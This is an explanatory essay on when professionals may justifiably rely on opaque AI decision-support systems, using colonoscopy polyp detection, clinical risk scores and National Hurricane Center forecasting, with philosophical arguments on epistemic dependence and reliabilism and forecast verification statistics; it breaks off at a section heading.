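# Relying on AI decision support in medicine and weather forecasting: when dependence is legitimate and when it erodes skill

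## What does it mean to depend on a system one cannot check?

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional a prediction, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Weather forecasters have used such software since computer models of the atmosphere came into use around the 1960s. In medicine, programs now mark suspicious spots on scans and live video, estimate a patient's risk of future harm, and answer clinical questions in prose. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot follow how they get from input to output. Users also often have no time to check an answer before acting on it. Both professions therefore have to ask whether it is reasonable to act on answers they haven't checked, and how years of doing so will affect their own abilities.

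During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist draws a camera on a flexible tube back through the colon and watches the video. GI Genius, a system for computer-aided detection (CADe), marks a possible lesion with a green square around that patch of the lining and a short, quiet sound, according to *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*, a notice from the FDA, the US device regulator. The endoscopist can then look closer, take a tissue sample, remove the growth or move on, but nothing on the screen explains why the system marked that spot.

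Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have more time and more conflicting advice. While a storm is active, they issue a forecast every six hours. In the timetable in Berg and Brown's *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (2013), model output, which forecasters call "guidance", arrives 70 minutes into the cycle, a call with other offices follows 50 minutes later, and the forecast is due at the three-hour mark. The center says a specialist may analyse as many as twelve models. Before dawn on 8 October 2026, with Hurricane Isaias strengthening in the Gulf, the physics-based models predicted a track further west than the AI-based models did. Papin, the forecaster on duty, explained in the center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that the official track stayed close to the previous one and leaned on two aids, the average of many runs of a Google DeepMind model and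 a corrected blend of several other models, because these had produced the best track forecasts that year.

### How the systems produce an output

A CADe system uses a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network receives each video frame as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the results on. The final output is the coordinates of a box and a score for how strongly the patch inside it resembles a polyp. To set the weights, an algorithm compares the network's boxes with ones people have drawn around polyps, and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the two closer. EndoMind, the system in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, was trained on more than 506,000 manual annotations. A box appears when the score passes a threshold,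 and a lower threshold catches more polyps but also puts more boxes around bubbles and folds. The endoscopist remains responsible for the final assessment of the marked region, as *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* specifies for another such product.

A clinical risk score turns facts in a patient's record into a number. The simple ones multiply each fact by a weight, add the results to get a sum $z$, and convert it to a probability with a formula such as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A doctor can do this on paper. Machine learning produces other scores from large sets of records, and these have far too many interacting weights to calculate by hand. Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, examines one of these, which rates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids.

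Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word or fragment of a word from large amounts of text. Further training steers them towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When a doctor types in a list of symptoms, the model generates its reply one fragment at a time. The reply usually includes reasons, so it looks easier to check than a green square. But the model generates those reasons in the same way as the recommendation, and they do not necessarily describe the computation that led to it.

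The oldest of these systems in weather forecasting is the physics-based model. Forecast centres first combine readings from balloons, buoys and satellites into an estimate of the present atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. The model then solves the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion (Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung, *Eos*, 2025) to calculate the state of the atmosphere a short time later, and repeats this step until it reaches the hour being forecast. The American GFS model has grid cells about 13 km across, so it can represent a single thundercloud only through approximate formulas. The computation is also slow. In an example from the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026), the GFS run that starts from conditions at noon finishes at about four o'clock, an hour after the forecast has gone out. Forecasters therefore use the run from six hours earlier, shifted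 to match the storm's observed position.

Model output statistics (MOS) correct a physics-based model's forecasts for local conditions. The model's value for a grid cell is an average over many square kilometres, but an airport needs the temperature at its own runway. Statisticians fit an equation that relates past model output for the place to the temperatures recorded there, for example $T = a + b\,T_{\text{model}} + c\,H_{\text{model}}$, where $H$ is humidity. If the model has tended to run two degrees too warm there, the equation subtracts two degrees. The hurricane center uses the same idea to forecast the strength of storms, with regressions on atmospheric variables from a physics-based model.

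A learned weather model starts from the same estimate of current conditions but doesn't solve the physics equations. Wallace Hogsett, the hurricane center's science operations officer, describes the method in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The model trains on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of the global atmosphere over several decades, and learns how pressure, wind and temperature vary together over space and time. Physics-based models help produce the reanalyses, so some physics enters the training data indirectly. Once trained, the model runs far faster than a physics-based one. It also makes different types of errors, which Hogsett considers an advantage for a forecaster who can consult both.

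### Believing on someone else's evidence

The endoscopist and the forecaster are both epistemically dependent, which means they hold or act on a belief because a person or system supplied it, without being able to check the grounds themselves. People depend on other people in this way too. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began with beliefs he had no evidence for, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a certain kind.

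In his argument, an expert A has evidence for a proposition *p* and a layman B has none. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B is then rational in believing *p*, even if B has not done the inquiry and perhaps never could, cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it. He argues that if B's belief were irrational, a very large share of what anyone believes in a complex culture would be irrational too, and the culture's members would become less rational as its knowledge grew, which he considers absurd.

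A layman who tried to escape this dependence by working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred, and a layman who checks one expert by asking others only lengthens the chain of dependence. But Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Where the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend judgement or admit that the choice has no rational basis.

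Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* at all seems too strong. He argues that the case for *p* is no stronger after B has heard about A than before. But if A is right nine times in ten on such matters, A's word ought to raise B's confidence in *p*, which makes it evidence in the probabilistic sense. Hardwig concedes that the disagreement depends on what one means by "evidence". He needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, and that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence.

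This last requirement causes trouble when the expert is a machine. People chose the equations in a physics-based weather model and can defend them, whereas the engineers of a learned model can explain how they trained it and how it did in tests, but nobody can give the grounds for this particular square or track. The user therefore cannot reason that A has good reasons for *p*, only that outputs of this sort have mostly turned out right. Hardwig declined to call this kind of probabilistic support evidence. Computational reliabilism relies on it, holding that evidence of a system's reliability can justify believing its outputs even if nobody can see how it works.

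Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. He suggests that in such cases the community may know the result even though no single member does. Each physicist can defend part of the work if challenged, however, which weakens the case for counting a neural network as a member of such a community. A detection network cannot respond to the objection that the patch inside its square is only a bubble, and a language model's response, however long, would be more of the same output whose reliability is in question.

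In another respect, a CADe system is easier to trust than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that part of the problem of trusting speakers is that they can lie as well as err. A CADe system has no career or colleagues to protect, so Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer apply instead to the company that sells it and may also have paid for its tests.

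The user also has expertise. An endoscopist knows what a polyp looks like, and a hurricane specialist knows what steers a storm. Hardwig remarks that experts often take the layman's role within their own field. A professional using a decision-support system takes that role only in part, because she can still judge some of its output herself.

### What a user can check

Someone who relies on a system might try to check how it works, the single output in front of her, or its track record, meaning the record of how well its past outputs matched what turned out to be true.

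| System | Method | Single output, before acting | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe | Closed | A box, by looking; a missing box, hardly | Partial: missed growths usually leave no record |
| Clinical risk score | Open if a short formula, otherwise closed | Rarely | Slow, and treatment can change the outcome |
| Medical language model | Closed | Against references, if there is time | Hard to score for free-form answers |
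| Physics-based weather model | Open in principle | Partly, against observations and other models | Within days |
| MOS | Open | Partly, in the same way | Within days |
| Learned weather model | Closed | Partly, with less to inspect | Within days |

Forecasters have never fully understood even the models that are open to inspection in principle. Stuart, Market and colleagues (2006), in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, drew on a meeting of as many as 200 meteorologists and concluded that all working forecasters failed to understand at least some aspect of the physics-based models, mostly because they lacked time for training. But forecasters could, in principle, find out how those models worked. James Franklin, a former hurricane center forecaster, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster". In *How AI is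 transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admitted to some discomfort at not knowing why the new models get the right answer. Doctors who use machine-learned systems must likewise decide whether to follow a recommendation without access to the logic behind it, as Pozzi notes.

A single output is easier for the endoscopist to check, but only when the system draws a box. She can then steer the camera to the green square and look, and if she removes the growth, a pathologist will examine it. When the screen stays empty, she can check the system only by doing the complete search she would have done without it. A risk score is harder still to check, since the event it predicts lies in the future. In Pozzi's example, the patient's account is the only available check on the score, but when the two conflict, the physician believes the score by default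 and withholds the drug.

A forecaster cannot observe tomorrow's storm, but can check whether the storm in the model resembles the real one. During Hurricane Melissa in 2025, a forecaster at the National Hurricane Center favoured the models that kept the storm weak for the next day or two, because winds high in the atmosphere would then steer it less, and called the resulting track a low-confidence forecast. Learned models make this kind of reasoning harder. In *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi rates them good for forecasting a storm's track and strength but not good for analysing its environment.

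The widest gap between the professions is in the track record. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, and by 10 October, two days after Papin's forecast, residents there were retrieving belongings from the wreckage. The more easterly AI guidance had been closer on the track, though Meszaros reports that the DeepMind model did worse than the official forecast on the storm's strength. Forecasters can add up such comparisons into a forecast skill score, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

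$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Forecasters score hurricane track forecasts against a baseline, a regression that uses the date and the storm's recent motion, position and strength but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 80, the forecast's error is 60% smaller, so its skill is 60%. An endoscopist gets laboratory results for what she removed but usually does not find out about anything she and the system both missed. In either field, a good record can mislead under distribution shift, when the cases a system is now used on differ from those it was built or tested on, as in a clinic with older cameras.

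### Errors of reliance and losses of skill

Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when an endoscopist removes harmless tissue because the system drew a square around it. Underreliance is rejecting an output when it is right. For example, a forecaster who distrusts learned models might move a storm's predicted track west, and the storm then goes east as the model predicted. Both terms depend on whether the output was correct, not on whether the user's decision was sensible at the time. Someone who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will overrely on it once, though the decision to follow it may have been sensible. An override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, can likewise correct an error or introduce one.

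Automation bias is the habit of following an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. An endoscopist shows it if she stops searching the parts of the image where the software has drawn no box. If the system is good, the habit may do no visible harm for a long time.

Deskilling happens when a person loses the ability to do a task unaided because a system has been doing it for them. An example is a forecaster who could once build a forecast from observations and charts but no longer can after years of editing model output. Never-skilling happens when a trainee never acquires an ability because a system did the work that would have taught it, as with a young endoscopist who has always had the system's boxes and has never learned to find a flat growth without them. These losses matter most when the system fails. Stuart and colleagues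 reported a proposal that forecasters should become something like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and step in at critical moments. The forecasters would go back to forecasting by hand if the computers broke down, which assumes they would still be able to.

Finding out whether they could requires a measure of performance. In colonoscopy, one such measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan* defines as the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has an ADR of 30%, whether each of the 30 had one adenoma or five. The ADR does not count the adenomas she missed, and it depends on who her patients are.

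To show that an endoscopist has lost skill, researchers have to switch the system off and compare her performance with her unaided performance before she began using it, on similar patients. A low figure on a given day is not enough, because she may search less carefully while the boxes are on and as well as ever once they are off. A Polish colonoscopy study made roughly this comparison across several centres. Even a real drop could be a lapse of attention that a week of unaided work would repair, so the measurement has to continue for some time after the system is switched off. Trainees have no earlier figure, so they have to be compared with people who learned without the system.

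## Can a good track record justify relying on an opaque system?

An endoscopist can check how often the boxes a network draws around patches of tissue have been right, even though she cannot find out why it drew a particular one. Computational reliabilism accepts such evidence as grounds for belief. It derives from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, people can rely on their eyesight without knowing optics. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

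### The argument from reliability

Durán and Jongsma imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses by steps that nobody can follow. Their case for believing its answers runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. Evidence from outside an algorithm can show that the algorithm is reliable.
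3. Nobody has to follow the algorithm's internal steps to gather that evidence.
4. For some opaque medical systems, people have gathered enough of it.
5. Medical staff are therefore justified in believing the results of those systems.

Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence, or "reliability indicators", from the earlier work on simulations. Verification and validation compare a system's answers with known solutions and with real measurements. In a robustness analysis, researchers vary a model's assumptions to see whether a result depends on one of them. A history of successful and failed implementations shows which ways of building such software have worked. Expert knowledge is the judgement of the specialists who assess the system. Durán and Jongsma give it the most attention because medicine depends so heavily on experts.

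The weak point is "most of the time" in the first premise. The formal version only makes a comparison:

$$P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{unreliable process, lucky so far})$$

A system that is right 60% of the time may do better than chance, but no one should use it to set a chemotherapy dose. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, even allows low predictive accuracy as long as the algorithm proves reliable overall. So the theory explains how evidence can support a belief, but not how much evidence is enough. That has to depend on how serious an error would be and what alternatives are available.

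A high score can also fail to justify believing a system's output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people who were convicted or wanted from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán takes this to mean that the network is right about 95% of the time, but strictly it means that, given one photo from each group, the network ranks the two correctly about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still argues that nobody is justified in concluding from a man's face that he is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not take into account.

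He concludes that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up, so it is more than a track record. A better test, such as one using new photos of both groups taken under identical conditions, might have exposed the face classifier's flaw without any theory of crime. But a tester needs some knowledge of the subject to think of that test.

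### Why transparency does not settle the matter

An alternative to relying on a track record is to justify an output by showing how the system reached it. Engineers often do this with a second program, which might colour the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma object that the user then has to believe that the coloured map represents what happened inside the first program. The second program may leave out relevant variables, so the user needs a reason to trust it too.

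They still count transparency as useful evidence of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that medicine does not always need it. Their argument requires only the weaker position that an explanation can strengthen the case for relying on a system, and that relying on a system without one can still be justified.

Their regress can also be stopped. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, lists ways to check an explanation, such as masking the features it highlights to see whether the system's performance drops, or comparing the output of several explanation methods. These checks work to a degree, but using them means treating the explanation as one more output whose reliability needs evidence. The grounds for believing an explanation program are therefore much the same as those for believing a polyp detector.

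### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't fully explain. They gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments with plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them developed the disease and died than in the comparison group.

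Some defenders of opaque systems conclude that careful testing should count for more than being able to explain how a system works. They argue that a hospital exposes patients to avoidable errors if it chooses a less accurate system because its staff can understand it. Hatherley and his co-authors, who defend interpretable systems, quote the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice".

The argument defeats the demand that we always know the mechanism, but the comparison with lithium is incomplete. A psychiatrist can say why she prescribes lithium to a particular patient, because she has diagnosed bipolar disorder and trials found that lithium helps people with that diagnosis. If a network supplies the diagnosis, she lacks that reason as well as the mechanism. Lithium is also still the substance that researchers tested, whereas a software company can change its product overnight.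 And it isn't always necessary to choose between accuracy and readability. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points to evidence that simple models often match complex ones when the data already consist of meaningful items, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

One well-known case supports both sides. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care and the treatment had lowered their risk. If a hospital had used its predictions to decide who could go home, asthmatics might have died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and adjust. A defender of opaque systems can correctly answer that the network was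 accurate at predicting deaths under usual care, and that nobody should use it for anything else without a new test. But readable weights can alert people to a danger they had not thought to test for.

### From a justified belief to a justified action

A doctor can be justified in believing that a patient has cancer but not in giving chemotherapy, because the patient may not want it. Durán and Jongsma accept this and give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and say they are putting safety first.

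A little arithmetic shows how they can disagree. Let $B$ be the benefit of early antibiotics to a baby who would otherwise develop the infection, $C$ the harm they do to a baby who would not, and $p$ the probability of infection. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

A doctor who thinks the benefit is 19 times the harm should treat when the risk is above 5%, while one who thinks it is four times the harm should treat only above 20%. If the algorithm estimates the risk at 10%, the first doctor treats and the second waits. More accurate risk estimates would not settle their disagreement about $B$ and $C$.

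Commentators in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* doubted that belief and action always separate so neatly in medicine. Alert thresholds support their doubt. If the system shows only "high risk" or "low risk", whoever chose the cut-off has already weighed missed infections against unnecessary antibiotics, and the doctor may not know how they made that trade-off.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma present computational reliabilism as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and say some of the resistance to it comes from a deep-rooted habit of looking to transparency. Their original article recommends that systems rank suitable treatments and show the risks and side effects of each, so that doctor and patient can choose by their own values. This works for a system that displays probabilities or options, but a doctor who gets only an alert also has to find out where the cut-off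 lies. Durán and Jongsma leave aside the risk that a health service could become less resilient if it hands decisions to reliable algorithms and stops training its staff properly.

### The average and the patient at hand

Suppose a system is right for 95% of all patients but for only 70% of a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases. Among 10,000 patients, the errors fall like this:

| Group | Patients | Errors | Accuracy |
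|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 350 | 96.3% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The subgroup contains one patient in twenty but accounts for nearly one error in three. The overall figure barely reflects this. If accuracy in the subgroup fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, overall accuracy would drop by only one point, to 94%. A trial with 200 patients would include about ten from the subgroup, too few to reveal the problem.

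A system's success rate can depend on the type of answer it gives as well as the type of patient. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and a system is right for 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 who are sick and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 16% of the flagged patients have the disease, so a doctor who believed every flag because "the system is 95% accurate" would be wrong about most of them. Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. Any single output belongs to many classes of output, each with its own success rate.

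Something similar seems to have happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local clinicians. This shows that success in American hospitals was weak evidence for what would happen elsewhere, though it does not prove that Watson was wrong, since treatment customs differ between countries.

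Reliabilists can reply that reliability has always depended on the kind of case. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives its user "defeasible" reasons, which further information can defeat. A doctor who knows only the 95% figure has a fair reason to believe the output. Once she learns that her patient belongs to the subgroup, she should use the 70% figure instead.

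This is a good reply, but it requires the doctor to do more than glance at the record. Her patient belongs to many groups, such as women over 80 or people scanned on an old machine, and nobody has accuracy figures for every combination. She needs the results for the narrowest group that includes her patient and had enough test cases. She also needs some idea of which differences are likely to matter, and she can get that only from medical knowledge or from knowing how the developers trained the system.

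### Who can vouch for the system?

Hardwig held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that deep learning breaks this chain. Scientists cannot recheck all of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust each other. Trust is more than reliance, because a colleague who invents data has betrayed you and a faulty thermometer has not. A scientist can use an instrument she doesn't understand because she trusts the people who built it and understand how it works.

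Nobody is in that position with a deep neural network. Its developers do not know everything it learned in training, so on Koskinen's view they cannot take informed responsibility for the choices built into its classifications, some of which may carry moral weight. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but finds that they ignore the question of responsibility. One of her examples is a small printed patch, designed by researchers, that made image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it. It is not entirely clear why the patch works, and testing on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the weakness.

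Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists rely on it although nobody can say everything it has learned. Ortmann argues that they need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly, but do not need to trust someone who understands the network.

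AlphaFold2 had both. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes a recurring blind test in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the laboratory results are public, and independent assessors judge the predictions. In the 2020 round, many of AlphaFold2's predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory structures. The testing has continued. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) explains that a later round kept single proteins in the programme partly to find where the methods still do poorly.

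Ortmann's reply succeeds by placing trust in the people who tested the system instead of the people who built it. That partly concedes Koskinen's point, because a record justifies little trust unless someone is accountable for it. AlphaFold2 is also an unusually easy case, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't change it, whereas a doctor who acts on a risk score may prevent the event it predicted. Even for AlphaFold2, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) notes that the predictions come without empirical tests. The paper still counts them as scientific knowledge, and abandons the idea that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

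Peters objects to Koskinen on different grounds, arguing that people can take responsibility for a system without understanding how it works internally, if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents, for example, are responsible for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they don't understand. He adds that scientists' minds are also opaque, even to the scientists themselves. Koskinen replied in 2024 that a scientist must at least be able to explain the basis of a classification on request. Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who points to plaques on a brain scan and cites her training and past accuracy. Those are good reasons for others to believe her, but they may not be everything that led her to the diagnosis.

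The comparison with the radiologist is stronger than the one with the parents. A radiologist's past accuracy gives a doctor a reason to believe a particular reading, and a well-tested network's accuracy can give the same kind of reason. Making a parent or a company liable lets an injured person sue, but it doesn't give a doctor any reason to believe a particular output.

### Is opacity new to weather forecasting?

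In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. Weather forecasting suggests that at least part of the problem is old. The grid of the American GFS model has roughly three million columns of air, each divided into layers, and no forecaster or team could retrace a ten-day run by hand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Koskinen cites, argued in 2009 that scientific simulations had already passed the limits of human understanding in this way. Boge and Paul Grünke call a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know all the elements that matter to it. Physics-based weather models fit that definition if every arithmetic step matters.

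Physics-based weather models differ from learned models in what people know about their parts. A GFS developer can say what each variable stands for and why the equation that updates it should hold. If the model produces too much rain, she can suspect the formula for thunderclouds, test it separately against measurements and replace it. She can also check whether the simulated atmosphere is gaining or losing mass when it should not. The individual weights of a learned model usually have no such meaning, so its developers often have to change the training and see whether the forecasts improve. Durán counts built-in scientific knowledge as an indicator of reliability in its own right, and compares it to the laws of optics behind a microscope.

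Theory helps most in conditions the track record does not cover. The equations of fluid motion still hold in a hurricane stronger than any on record, so forecasters have some reason to trust a physics-based model there, though its approximate formulas for clouds may fail in extreme conditions. A learned model was trained on few such storms or none, and its success with ordinary storms is a weaker reason to trust it in extreme ones.

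A forecaster need not always prefer the physics-based model when it disagrees with the AI model. A forecaster who had rejected the AI guidance on Isaias because nobody could explain it would have made a worse track forecast.

### Conditions for warranted reliance

A hospital or forecast office can check a system against the following conditions before its staff rely on it:

1. Someone has tested the system on the task for which staff will use it. A good record on hurricane tracks is not evidence about hurricane strength.
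2. What the system predicts has a recognised connection with what the user wants to know. The face classifier fails here, however high its score.
3. The testers used cases that were not in the training data, and took the correct answers from an independent source, such as a pathologist or a weather station.
4. The tests included enough cases from the user's own setting, and from each group where there is reason to expect trouble, to give separate error rates. Where they did not, staff treat the system as untested for that group.
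5. Professionals who use the system do better than they would with the best available alternative, including a simpler model that they can read. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* treats this kind of gain from combining person and system as itself a sign of reliability.
6. People with no stake in the result ran or checked the tests, and a named person or body answers for their quality.
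7. Someone repeats the tests after each update or change of equipment. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, treats trustworthiness as relative to a time for this sort of reason, so last year's result may not cover this year's version.
8. The user knows how the system trades missed cases against false alarms, and weighs what each error would cost this patient or this stretch of coast before acting.

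## How is the track record of a weather model or a clinical system established?

To establish a system's track record, a forecast office or hospital needs someone to compare the system's past outputs with what happened. A hurricane forecaster can do this within days, but a radiologist may wait years to learn that a scan she cleared contained a cancer. Nobody ever finds out whether some clinical predictions were right.

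### Scoring a hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts every year. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the latest results. Every six hours, the center forecasts a storm's position and strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the storm, specialists review the observations and reconstruct its path and strength, called the "best track". The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same hour. If the center issues a special update between two regular forecasts, it still scores the original forecast.

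The best track involves some judgement. Specialists smooth out brief wobbles, so the observed position of a hurricane with a clear eye may differ from its best-track position by five or ten miles. That is small beside the average error of a two-day forecast, which in the Atlantic in 2025 was 53.4 nautical miles, or about 99 km. The baseline missed by 190.6 nautical miles on average. The forecast skill score is therefore

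$$100 \times \frac{190.6 - 53.4}{190.6} = 72\%,$$

which means that the official error was 28% of the baseline's.

Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps to show whether larger errors came from worse forecasting or from storms that were harder to predict. In 2025 the average two-day error in wind speed was 13.7 knots, up from 10.0 knots over the previous five years. But the baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, so skill, the percentage by which the forecasts' error is lower than the baseline's, increased slightly from 39.4% to 40.7%. The storms were unusually hard to predict. Three reached Category 5, and there were 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours.

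The baseline is a less reliable guide at longer range. From 1990 to 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and his co-authors also consider it less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

### The DeepMind model against the official forecast

The center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. The table gives average Atlantic track errors for that season, in nautical miles. It includes only forecasts for which every model in the comparison was available, so the official figure for 48 hours differs slightly from the one above. The DeepMind column is the average of that model's many runs.

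| Hours ahead | Baseline | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 |
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the DeepMind model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. Two days ahead, the model's error was 16% smaller, which matters to a town near the edge of the warning area, although the gap on the skill scale was only 78% to 74%. The model had a clearer lead at long range in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 56.7 nautical miles four days ahead, against 77.8 for the official forecast.

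The official forecast already draws on the models it is compared with, so its errors do not show how well forecasters would do without those models. Forecasters also trade some accuracy for steadiness, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. That choice may explain part of the gap in accuracy between the official forecast and the models.

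Official forecasts did better than the models at predicting rapid intensification. The center measured this with the critical success index,

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}},$$

which ignores the many occasions when nobody predicted rapid intensification and none occurred. Among storms that did intensify rapidly, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models and caught a larger share of the episodes. The comparison pools 2023 to 2025, however, and the center had the DeepMind model for only part of the last of those seasons, so it is mainly evidence about older models.

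DeepMind's lead in forecasting hurricane tracks grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures that James Franklin compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track errors five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its errors in storm strength were about the same. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model's track forecasts were still ahead for the season by mid-October, after Isaias. The physics-based ensembles, which are sets of runs from slightly different starting conditions, had track errors for Isaias more than double the five-year average and put its landfall at least a day too late. Three days ahead, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within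 a few hours.

All of these 2026 figures are preliminary, and the Atlantic ones are based on few storms. The Atlantic had ten named storms, and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). A forecaster in Miami who relies on the model's 2026 record is therefore relying largely on its performance in the eastern Pacific.

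The record of one AI model is also a poor guide to another, or even to a different output of the same model. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks nearly as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 the model's developers added a correction that cut the strength errors to a third in tests on the previous year's storms.

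Track records also go out of date when models are updated. Meszaros quotes Lowry saying AI models get updates within months or even weeks, whereas physics-based models get them once a year at best. The comparison with the official forecast is also becoming less independent, because the center added the DeepMind model to some of its blended aids in 2026, its operations chief told AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

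### Weather outside the training data

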